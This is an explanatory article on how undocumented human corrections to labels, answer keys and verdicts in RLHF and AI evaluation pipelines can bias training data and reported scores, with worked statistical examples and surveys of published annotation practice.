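# Undocumented human corrections in AI feedback and evaluation pipelines

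## What an undocumented correction is and why a correct one can still mislead

An undocumented correction is a change that a person makes to a label, record, output, test item or verdict in an AI pipeline without leaving a trace that a later reader can find. Developers of language models rely on people to supply the judgments from which a model learns how to behave, and to write, run and grade the tests that measure the result. At both stages, people also fix mistakes, usually as part of the job.

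Suppose a rater (a person who labels, ranks or scores model outputs) compares two answers to a question about a medicine's dose. The rater marks answer A as much better because it is clearer, then rereads both and changes the mark to "slightly better". A reviewer, who checks raters' work and may change, reject or settle it, looks up the dose, finds that A has it wrong, and switches the preference to B. The database overwrites the old value each time, so it keeps only the final preference label (a record of which of two model answers someone judged better), which is B. That label is correct, but someone who opens the file later cannot tell that two people disagreed, that the reviewer chose B because of a factual error the rater had missed, or that the reviewer checked this pair and skipped the next.

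### From judgments to a trained model

Developers usually train on such labels with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form, which has four steps. Raters rank different outputs for the same prompt. If several raters ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the results to train a reward model, which can score any output, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences.

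People still do a good deal of this work. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated replies.

Even without a reviewer, several processing steps often separate a stored label from what any one rater entered. For the dataset released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five raters scored each pair of answers from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise stored their rounded average. If five raters enter -2, -2, -1, 1 and 3, the stored preference is -2, and the two people who preferred the second answer have no effect on it. Wang and colleagues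 published this rule, so readers at least know that outliers were removed.

The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points for A gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the stored labels as probable as possible, and the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its probability. With A ahead by 2, the penalty is 0.13 for a label favoring A and 2.13 for a label favoring B. So when a reviewer switches a label that the reward model already fits well, a pair that had little effect on the scores now has a large one. This is desirable if the switch is right, but it also means that a few switched labels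 can affect training more than their share of the data suggests.

In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater, though people often check or adjust its labels. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose language model first labels every pair. The team trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how well the reward model's scores fit the labels. People then label some of the pairs that fit poorly, where the language model's mistakes cluster. The method reverses the labels of the worst-fitting pairs without a human check. The cycle then repeats with a new reward model. Xu and colleagues matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. But the resulting dataset mixes unchecked machine labels, human labels and automatic reversals, which a reader can tell apart only if each label is marked with its origin.

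### From test items to a reported score

An evaluation starts with a set of test items and an answer key, the stored correct answers or tests that a grader uses to check a model's output. Evaluators run the model on each item, sometimes more than once. A program, a person or another model grades each run and gives a verdict, the final decision of pass or fail, or safe or unsafe. The evaluators then average the verdicts.

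*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes RewardBench, a test for reward models, as a set of 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher. The overall score is the mean of four category scores, so changing one verdict in a small category moves the total more than changing one in a large category.

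People step in because answer keys and model graders both make errors. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 determined the "correct" choice for some of RewardBench's harder chat items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) reported guidance from Google that model graders can favour longer answers, give different results when the options change order, miss unsafe outputs, and score related models more highly. An evaluator who sees a grader pass an unsafe answer has good reason to override the grade.

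### Measuring agreement between raters

Teams commonly judge the quality of labels by how much raters agree. The simplest measure is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of conversations labelled for safety, reports about 74% agreement. Raw agreement can overstate the quality of labels, because two raters who each call 90% of items safe, choosing at random, still agree 82% of the time.

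Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. For ordered scores, many teams weight disagreements quadratically, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

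Corrections change kappa as well as the labels. In *HelpSteer2*, weighted kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest of up to five ratings, removed raters it did not trust, and put every annotation through at least two human reviews. It reached 0.791 after the team also dropped the roughly 10% of samples with the widest remaining disagreement. The whole process removed about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines may well have improved agreement, but removing outliers raises kappa by construction, and the final figure does not separate the two effects.

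*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Part of the gap may exist because this figure measures agreement on preferences between two answers, while the higher one measures agreement on helpfulness ratings. But *Diverging Preferences* also counts 12,000 pairs where the released dataset has 10,681, so the lower figure probably includes pairs that the HelpSteer2 team had removed. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which stage of the cleaning it comes from.

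### Four questions to ask of any correction

A rater may correct their own label, but often someone with more authority makes the change, and the stored value can be the same even when the reasons are quite different. Ghosh and colleagues gave their raters at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels. Interviewees in *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) said that at annotation companies a quality analyst, then a senior analyst, then a project manager checked the data before it went to the client. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of two such companies, found that reviewers and quality analysts also changed labels to match what the client expected.

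The effect of an undocumented correction depends on what the person changed. Switching a label keeps the item in the data, but excluding an item, a rater or a test run before anyone computes results leaves no value to question. Changing an answer key affects even more results, since it alters the score of every model later graded against it and makes earlier scores hard to compare with new ones.

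Readers of a correction need to know whether the person who made it could see the model's answer or knew which model it came from, because a suggested answer can pull a reviewer towards it. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023), one of the people checking a machine's transcriptions worried that its suggested labels were influencing her. This is one person's worry, not a measurement, but checkers in AI feedback also usually start from the machine's label. The same problem arises in evaluation when someone settles an ambiguous answer knowing whose model wrote it. Ghosh and colleagues guarded against a related influence by telling raters to look only at their own labels.

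Corrections can be documented to different degrees. *SenseAI* (2026), a dataset of financial sentiment labels, stores the model's original classification, the human correction and the type of edit for each corrected item. A published total, such as HelpSteer2's report that half of all annotations were removed, gives the scale of the changes but not which way the removed labels leaned. A correction is fully undocumented when the new value replaces the old one without an audit trail (a time-ordered log of the original value, the new value, the author and the reason), even if there was a good reason for the change.

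### Error, disagreement and fraud

Random errors in preference data blur the difference between good and bad answers without consistently favouring either. Researchers can model this noise. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), for example, treats a minority of wrong labels as outliers and estimates their effect alongside the reward model. A correction differs because a person chose which item to change and in which direction.

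Reviewers will often encounter honest disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and found that raters preferred different answers on about 39% of pairs, not counting those where no rater had more than a slight preference. A reviewer who "corrects" one of those labels assumes that there is a right answer. Coyne's account helps to decide when that assumption holds. If raters only extend the designers' preferences to new cases, the designers may overrule them freely. If raters supply evidence about a fact, such as a dose, or about what a community finds offensive, their judgment should count even when the designers disagree. If raters represent the public and have some authority of their own, overruling them defeats the purpose of asking them. Whether an edit fixes an error or removes a legitimate view can therefore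 depend on the raters' role in the project.

People who make undocumented corrections are usually trying to improve the data, whereas fraud involves an intention to deceive or do damage. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that OpenAI contractors had lost work for secretly using AI to do their tasks. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. If a file holds only final labels, a reader cannot tell a sabotaged label from a careful revision, so honest teams have a reason to keep records too.

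### Which items get a second look

A correction can be right and still bias the total score, because the items that get rechecked are not chosen at random. Say a model passes 80 of 100 test items. An evaluator rechecks the 20 failures, finds 5 where the answer key was wrong and the model right, fixes the key, and reports 85. Among the 80 passes, which no one rechecked, are 4 where the model and the key share a wrong answer, so the true score is 81. All five corrections were right, but they turned a score that was 1 point too low into one that is 4 points too high. Statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant resolution.

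Random checking has a different effect. Leads on the AEGIS2.0 project re-examined at least 15 randomly chosen items in every 100 that three raters had completed. If a checker fixes every error in a random 15% of items, errors in both directions fall by about 15% on average, and the total moves closer to its true value. This is true even if the checker keeps no notes, but outsiders then couldn't confirm that the items were chosen at random.

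Most review is selective because checking takes effort and some items look more doubtful than others. *ReAct* (2022), a dataset of review comments with five raters each, documents one such review. One of its two labels was rechecked only where no more than two raters agreed on it. Rechecking broke a tie in 34 cases and led to a label outside the raters' top choices in 18 more. The paper concludes from the small number of changes, about 1.5% of cases, that the annotations were very good. But the review skipped any item on which three or more raters had made the same mistake, so the low rate of changes is weak evidence about the labels that most raters agreed on.

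Removing raters can have a much larger effect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two RLHF datasets and filtered out the raters whose answers were most inconsistent, which many teams would consider routine data cleaning. The majority judgment on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so they had not been cancelling out. Ghafouri and colleagues excluded these raters openly, to measure the effect. Their result shows how far a defensible clean-up can move the labels, but not how often teams do the same thing without saying so.

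## Listing the points where people can change the data, and what is usually left unreported

A team can only record changes at steps where it knows they happen, so it first has to list those steps. Raters, project managers and engineers each see a different part of the process, so the list usually needs input from all of them.

### Drawing a map of the pipeline

The map has one row for each step at which a person, or a program that a person set up, can alter the data. Each row lists who can make a change, which tool they use, whose instructions they follow, and what the system stores afterwards.

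The easiest way to list the points where people can change the data is to work backward from the file used for training, or from the table of verdicts behind a published score. For each file, whoever is making the list asks which earlier file it came from and who or what made the changes. The project plan is a less reliable starting point. Muller and Strohmayer (2022), in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences*, argue that data teams improvise when effort, scale or cost makes a plan hard to follow, and that they rarely record how or why they departed from it.

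The "who" column should list everyone who can edit the data, whatever their job title, because a manager whose job is to monitor progress may still be able to overwrite a label. The tool matters because it often determines whether the old value is kept. A labelling platform may keep every submission, but if someone downloads a spreadsheet, edits it and uploads it again, the new version may replace the old one.

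Raters also receive instructions outside the official guidelines. For example, a team lead might write in a chat channel that raters should stop penalising long answers. Labels made after that message reflect a slightly different standard, but the guidelines keep the same version number.

Testing the system is a safer way to fill in the last column than asking how it works. The person drawing the map can enter a dummy pair of answers, change its label at each step, and then look for the old labels in the final file and the logs. If an old label is missing, real changes at that step are also undocumented. Steps that remove items need the same test, to find out whether anyone could later retrieve a removed item and the reason for its removal.

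The map should also note which copy of the data each model was trained on. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a record from storage does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. If an engineer fixes a label after training and overwrites the file, the stored data no longer match what the model learned from.

A table for an evaluation needs the same columns but different rows, for places where people may be able to edit a test item or its answer key, repeat a run, override a grader's verdict, or leave items out of the average.

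### A worked example with three layers

Suppose a laboratory pays a contractor to label 10,000 pairs of answers to questions about personal finance. Two raters label each pair, a second-level reviewer at the contractor settles disputes, and the laboratory's own data team prepares the file for training. The map might look like this:

| Step | Who can change the data | Tool | Whose instruction | What remains afterwards |
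|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing prompts | Laboratory engineer | Script with a privacy filter | Laboratory's privacy policy | The filtered prompt |
| First rating | Two raters | Labelling platform | Laboratory's guidelines and messages from a team lead | Each rater's latest label |
| Second-level review | Contractor's reviewer | Same platform, with rights to edit | Contractor's target for agreement | The reviewer's choice, typed over the losing label |
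| Delivery | Contractor's project manager | Spreadsheet | Contract with the laboratory | Two labels per pair, without names |
| Cleaning | Laboratory's data team | Notebook of code | Request from the team training the reward model | The pairs that passed |

The two raters disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so their agreement is 80%. The reviewer has time to settle 1,200 of these disagreements, and does so by replacing the label they reject with the one they accept. The labels in the delivered file match on 9,200 pairs, so the contractor reports 92% agreement. The data team wants only clear preferences, so it drops the 800 pairs where the labels still differ.

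The training file now holds 9,200 pairs that all look unanimous, although the raters disagreed on 1,200 of them, about 13%. The data team meant to exclude all disputed pairs but excluded only those the reviewer had not reached. If the reviewer tends to favour the shorter answer in close calls, the reward model will learn some of that habit, and nobody at the laboratory can identify the pairs it came from.

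Everyone in this example followed instructions, and each of the reviewer's decisions may have been reasonable. From the row count, an outsider who knew that the laboratory had ordered 10,000 pairs could work out that 800 were missing, but could not detect the 1,200 overwritten labels. Recording the reviewer's choices in a separate field would have kept the original labels visible.

Some changes affect labels indirectly. Coyne notes that designers can check raters' work against "gold" labels that the designers supply, and that they must decide whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. An engineer who edits a gold label can change who stays on the project, and so change many later labels, without opening the preference file. Gold labels should therefore have their own row.

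### What reporting on contractors adds

Commercial projects have layers similar to those in this example, although outsiders know about them mainly from journalism and surveys of workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that recruit professionals such as programmers and lawyers to train models for firms like OpenAI and Meta. A laboratory that buys labels this way may depend on another company for any record of who wrote or changed them.

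On OpenAI's Project Lily, data can change before a rater scores it. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs users' conversations through a model that removes personal information. The company acknowledges that this filter can remove too much or too little. Contractors may therefore judge an answer against a different prompt from the one the user wrote. If the filter removes a town's name, for example, advice that depends on local rules may look oddly specific.

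The project's instruction guide also tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns. A map would need to show who decides what happens to those tasks and whether they return to the dataset. If they do not, the training data will contain fewer of the sensitive conversations in which a model's behaviour may matter most. The data can change at these points, but that does not show that OpenAI changes anything without a record.

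Contractors' instructions also affect how easily someone can later overrule their labels. One guide that Cox saw asks for answers that are "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. These aims are compatible, but two careful people could draw the line between warmth and flattery in different places. A reviewer could change a label in either direction and cite the guidance, so no one could tell the reason from the new label alone.

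Many raters say they lack the training or time to do the work well. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 in-depth interviews. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately.

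These figures are workers' own assessments, collected by a union and an advocacy group that campaign on their behalf, and are not counts of errors or corrections. But if they are roughly accurate, reviewers will find plenty to fix. A laboratory that sees only the final labels might conclude that its guidelines work well when reviewers are making up for poor training.

The map should also record what produced each label. Some raters secretly use AI, as the dismissed OpenAI contractors did, so a label stored under a person's name may come from a model. Where a project permits AI tools, one field could show whether the rater chose the label alone, accepted a model's suggestion or changed that suggestion.

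### How data teams lose track of their own changes

Muller and Strohmayer's essay draws on other researchers' studies of data workers and has no sample of its own. It describes data preparation as a stack of layers. People working on one layer take the output of the layer below as given, and gradually lose sight of the choices that produced it.

If a table is missing some incomes, one worker might fill the gaps with plausible values and pass the table on. The next worker then removes outliers without knowing which incomes people reported and which ones a colleague filled in. The table no longer shows which records were removed, and often doesn't show why they were considered outliers. If the outlier rule removed most of the disabled people in the data, it may be that nobody who uses the table later notices.

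Muller and Strohmayer see the same thing happen with labels. Once a team has stored a single "ground truth" value for a record, a label that barely won a vote looks as certain as a unanimous one. They also suggest a financial motive, because labelling is expensive and admitting that some labels are uncertain might mean paying for more.

Some forgetting of this kind is harmless. Programmers routinely use a function without thinking about the code inside it, which lets them concentrate on the problem they are solving. But they can usually open the function and read it. Muller and Strohmayer argue that much of the forgetting in data work cannot be reversed in this way, because nobody kept the earlier values or the reasons for changing them.

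Code may not show how people changed the data, though it is often treated as a sufficient record. Rule and colleagues analysed a million Jupyter notebooks on GitHub and found that written explanations were relatively scarce, even though notebooks let people put them next to their code. They also found that data workers often try several contradictory treatments of the same data. A reader may therefore find three ways of handling outliers in a notebook and no indication of which one produced the final file.

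Public notebooks are not a sample of the code that AI laboratories use, and a company may require better documentation for a training run than people provide for their own experiments. Still, data workers report the problem. In a study by Kery and colleagues, programmers listed questions they wanted to be able to ask about their own past work, including "Find me how I cleaned the data from start to finish".

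People also have reasons to hide such choices. Muller and Strohmayer observe that forgetting is convenient for whoever cleaned the data, since others are then less likely to question their decisions. Companies may keep a whole pipeline secret to protect intellectual property. Their essay proposes attaching a history of changes to each dataset but warns against using it for surveillance. Workers could revisit their own edits, while managers would see only that someone had made a change. This protects workers, but it conflicts with an auditor's need to know whether one reviewer made most of the changes.

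### What published papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of what researchers disclose about human labelling. It covers papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main conferences and a journal in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. A search of titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" found 1,995 candidate papers. Of these, 1,603 contained human annotation, and together they described 2,667 annotation tasks.

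A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To check the model's answers, the team coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand. At least two people coded each paper, and they settled disagreements through discussion or with a third person. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as the human coders had matched one another (79.2%). It matched the individual coders' answers from before the discussions 74.8% of the time.

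The hand-coded set began with 61 papers. The team dropped those in which it could not settle the number of tasks, and those with a complicated structure and more than three tasks. The exclusion is documented, but it means nobody tested the model on the papers people found hardest to follow.

The table shows how often papers reported five details that bear on the quality of the labels or on later changes to them.

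| Detail reported | All tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the team recruited raters | 90.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Filtering after annotation | 25.1% | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| How the team settled disagreements (adjudication) | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| Training of raters | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% |

Papers usually disclosed where raters came from, but much less often what happened to the labels after they were collected. Between the two periods, the share of tasks with released guidelines roughly doubled, but reporting of filtering fell and reporting of adjudication hardly changed.

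For 637 tasks, papers reported how disagreements were settled. More than half of these, 336, used a majority vote, which doesn't require anyone to edit a label. In another 219, the raters discussed the item until they agreed, or an expert or additional rater decided. These cases, about 8% of all tasks, are the clearest examples of papers disclosing that someone reviewed a disputed label and chose its final value.

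The category for no adjudication includes tasks with one rater per item and tasks where the researchers averaged the scores, so many of the other papers had no dispute to settle, and we can't conclude that their researchers hid a correction. The filtering figure is also rough. Before discussing their answers, the human coders agreed on whether a paper reported filtering for only 66.2% of tasks, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.194. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute low agreement in such categories to incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers.

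The rates could be optimistic for the field as a whole, because the sampled papers mention human annotation in the title or abstract and may describe it more fully than others do. The team compared its sample with a random one and found mostly modest differences, though a few reached 16 to 18 percentage points.

Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than studies that used people to build a dataset, and the gap lasted throughout the period. After adjusting for year of publication, dataset studies were still substantially more likely to report at least one form of quality control. This is a concern because the human judgments in an evaluation often directly support a paper's main claim, such as that one model writes better summaries than another. Readers who cannot tell whether the researchers removed any ratings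 have little basis for judging a narrow win for one model.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting then rose faster than its earlier trend. They scored each task by the share of applicable details its paper reported. The average score rose steadily until 2021, edged up in 2022, and then grew more slowly than before. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

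One possible explanation is that the checklist formalized habits that were already spreading, since NeurIPS, another major AI conference, had introduced a similar list in 2021. The slowdown affected both dataset and evaluation studies, so the growing number of evaluation studies cannot fully explain it. But the comparison covers only four years on each side and includes no similar group of papers without a checklist, so it can't show what would have happened if the checklist had not been introduced.

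Missing information does not show whether a correction took place. A paper that does not mention filtering may describe data that nobody filtered, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly decline to treat missing reports as evidence that a practice was absent. The audit's form did not cover how many labels an expert changed or in which direction, so a paper may count as reporting expert adjudication without giving these details.

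The audit also covers research papers, not the internal records of companies that train commercial models. Coyne surveyed landmark RLHF papers and found that technical reports often give only partial justification, or none, for their choices about selecting raters, writing instructions, checking answers and combining labels. An outsider could fill in some of the "who" column of a map from such a report, but would probably have to ask the laboratory what it stored after each change.

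## Raters who revise answers and reviewers who overrule or remove raters

Most files keep only the final label, so the best evidence about how raters and reviewers change labels comes from experiments that saved every version.

### What translators changed on a second look

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google experiment in which professional translators revised earlier judgments of translated news articles. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which a rater marks each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the revision round, translators could delete, change or add to the marks already on a text.

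Three translators had marked each document. One later revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also each revised marks from a different automatic system, one built on GPT-4 and the other on Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody told the translators where the marks came from. The table gives each action as a percentage of the existing marks.

| Action | Own marks | A colleague's marks | A machine's marks |
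|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English: deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| Chinese–English: changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Chinese–English: added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 173.8% |
| English–German: deleted | 10.2% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
| English–German: changed | 6.4% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| English–German: added | 41.0% | 54.6% | 202.1% |

In Chinese–English translation, the translators deleted or changed almost 20% of their own marks, 38% of a colleague's and 52% of a machine's. They may have recognised some of their own work, but otherwise the differences reflect how much they agreed with the marks, not their opinion of who or what made them.

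Raters added more error marks than they deleted in every setting, so revision mainly caught errors they had missed the first time. It also made the translations look worse. When translators revised their own Chinese–English marks, the number of marks rose by about 19%. If a team revised the marks for only one translation system without recording it, that system would seem to make more errors than its rivals.

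Riley and colleagues also tested whether revisers trusted existing marks too much by planting false "major" errors in one document per language pair, on words that none of the three translators had marked. On average, revisers left 12.8% of these errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Some revisers also edited a false mark without deleting it, so 17.7% and 29.2% of the false errors survived in some form. A few revisers account for much of the false marking that remained. The median reviser left 8.8% unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German reviser left 78.8%.

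Even so, revision seems to have improved the marks overall. Riley and colleagues had no answer key, so they measured whether revision made separate groups of translators agree more. They compared one translator's marks with those of two colleagues, who had revised each other's work but never seen the first translator's. In English–German, the groups ranked two translations the same way about 57% of the time before revision and 65% after both groups had revised. In Chinese–English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%. A false mark accepted by one group could not have caused this rise, because the other group never saw it.

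All the revisers were professional translators who did this work regularly, and all the texts were news. Less experienced raters might accept more false marks or find fewer missed errors.

### How often people repeat their own choices

Someone who revises a label can usually see the old one, which may make them reluctant to change it. Repeat-judgment studies remove that influence by asking people the same question again and hiding their earlier answer.

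*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small study in which participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details they had supplied and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

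A simple model turns this rate into an estimate of how reliable a single label is. Suppose that a person has a settled preference for one answer and records it with probability a each time. The two labels match if both reflect that preference or both are slips:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68

This simplifies to a² − a + 0.16 = 0, so a is 0.8 or 0.2. If people record their real preference more often than not, a is 0.8 and one label in five is a slip. The same calculation gives about 0.85 for the "much better" pairs and 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones.

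With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone would allow a repeat rate from about 57% to 78%, which puts *a* between 0.69 and 0.87. The uncertainty is larger than this because all the comparisons came from ten people.

The model also depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

- **Independent slips.** If people remembered some of their choices after three days, they probably repeated some slips too. In that case a is below 0.8.
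- **Symmetric slips.** A person who always chose the answer on the left would repeat every choice if the layout stayed the same, even if half the labels were wrong.
- **Equal difficulty.** Suppose people always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64%. They would still match 68% of the time, but the average value of a would be 0.68.
- **Two possible answers.** The scale included "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be moves to a tie, whereas the model counts every mismatch as a reversal.
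- **A fixed preference.** Someone may really have changed their mind in three days, and then both labels were right when they entered them.

Even if all the assumptions held, a would measure only how well a label matches the rater's own preference. A rater who consistently prefers confident answers, including false ones, would have a high value of a.

The repeat rate also isn't an upper limit on how well a model can predict the labels, because a repeat compares two labels that can each contain a slip, while a prediction is compared with only one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy on the "much better" pairs as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. Under the simple model, however, a program that always predicted people's settled preferences correctly would match about 85% of those labels.

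Raters are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. They later saw some pairs again with the order reversed, and every new rating fell within one point of the old one. Two different raters came that close in only 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the type of similarity. Agreement within one point is a looser standard than making the same choice between two answers, though, because a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a win into a tie.

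A rater's stability can also differ between parts of the same task. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had designed the categories. One expert is weak evidence about raters in general, but a team could easily run the same check on its own tasks.

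### What the final label leaves out

When a rater judges the same pair of answers differently on two occasions, that is evidence about the pair as well as the rater. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 95% of the time in the half of a dataset where the pairs are clear, and 55% of the time in the half where they are close. Two independent judgments by that rater will differ on 9.5% of the clear pairs and 49.5% of the close ones. A pair with differing judgments therefore has about an 84% chance of being close, compared with about 36% for a pair with matching judgments.

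If the file keeps only the latest answer, the reader is back to 50% for every pair. The stored label has the same form whether the rater was sure or nearly guessing, so neither the reader nor a reward model trained on it can distinguish the two cases.

Revisions during ordinary work are harder to interpret than repeat judgments. A rater who switches from A to B after looking up a medicine's dose has probably become more certain, but one who switches back and forth over tone probably hasn't. The earlier rating is most useful when the rater also gives a reason for changing it.

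*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on 291 pairs with a strong preference, because "slightly better" judgments were so unstable. The researchers could select these pairs because they had stored the strength of each preference. Results on clear cases may not carry over to close ones, but readers can see that the researchers left the close ones out.

### Overruling a rater and settling disputes

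Reviewers also make mistakes. If a rater and a reviewer each pick the better answer 80% of the time, independently of each other, they will disagree on 32% of pairs. If the reviewer overrules the rater every time they disagree, half of the changes will correct a label and half will introduce an error, so the labels will be no more accurate overall than before.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would fix 18% of all labels and spoil 8%. A third judge would also help, because the majority of three people who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. The final file looks much the same in all these cases. Reporting that a senior reviewer settled every dispute is therefore weak evidence of quality unless the team also measured how often the reviewer is right.

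Some projects ask raters to check one another's labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label, then judged whether their own and their colleagues' labels and explanations were valid. Agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after colleagues rejected more.

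Colleagues caught problems that the original raters had missed. Of 153 rejected "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only because colleagues objected. As with HelpSteer2, though, removing the labels that stand out would have raised agreement in any case. With the explanations, a later reader can see why someone chose an unusual label and judge whether the group was right to reject it.

Raters who score texts a second time can agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored texts by how subjective they were, and the initial correlations between pairs of raters were weak, none stronger than 0.24. Two of the raters later scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than the correlation between either rater's new and old scores.

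The raters may have come to understand the task in the same way. Part of the change could also be statistical, because the largest initial gaps probably included some slips, and people rarely make the same slip twice. The raters did not agree easily in the first round, but a reader who saw only the final scores would think the task was fairly easy to agree on.

Once two raters have discussed an item until they agree, their labels are no longer independent, and a kappa calculated from them mostly measures whether the discussion succeeded. Teams that want to know how hard the task was need to calculate agreement from the labels raters gave before the discussion.

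### Planted questions, repeated questions and pay

Many teams plant questions with gold labels in a rater's work, and may use the results to decide who gets a bonus and who stays on the project. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers to such questions should be certain, because a careful rater can easily "fail" a close call. The questions should also look like ordinary items, so that raters cannot spot them and work carefully only on those.

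The team tested two kinds of check question with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Some raters saw planted questions that looked like the rest of the task, and others saw obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The team then compared how accurately raters who passed and raters who failed had labelled the ordinary items. The gap in accuracy was wider for the disguised questions, so they better separated careful raters from careless ones.

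The team found questions with certain answers by choosing the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six existing datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. This method takes little work, but it could remove raters for disagreeing with a model. If the model has a bias that people share, such as favoring long answers, raters who resist it will fail more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidate questions, which should catch at least the more obvious cases.

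Checking raters against an expert works poorly when few items have a clear answer, which is often the case in preference tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who answers a share η of items carefully and the rest at random. This rater agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c is near 1 if careful people and the expert almost always choose the same answer, and near 0 if most items have two answers that are nearly equally good.

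Suppose careful raters and the expert would each choose answer A 60% of the time. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert on 52% of items and a completely careless one on 50%, so telling them apart would take thousands of checks. If careful raters and the expert would each choose A 90% of the time, the careful rater's agreement rises to 82%. On three of the four real datasets the paper examined, even an ideal expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to assess them reasonably well.

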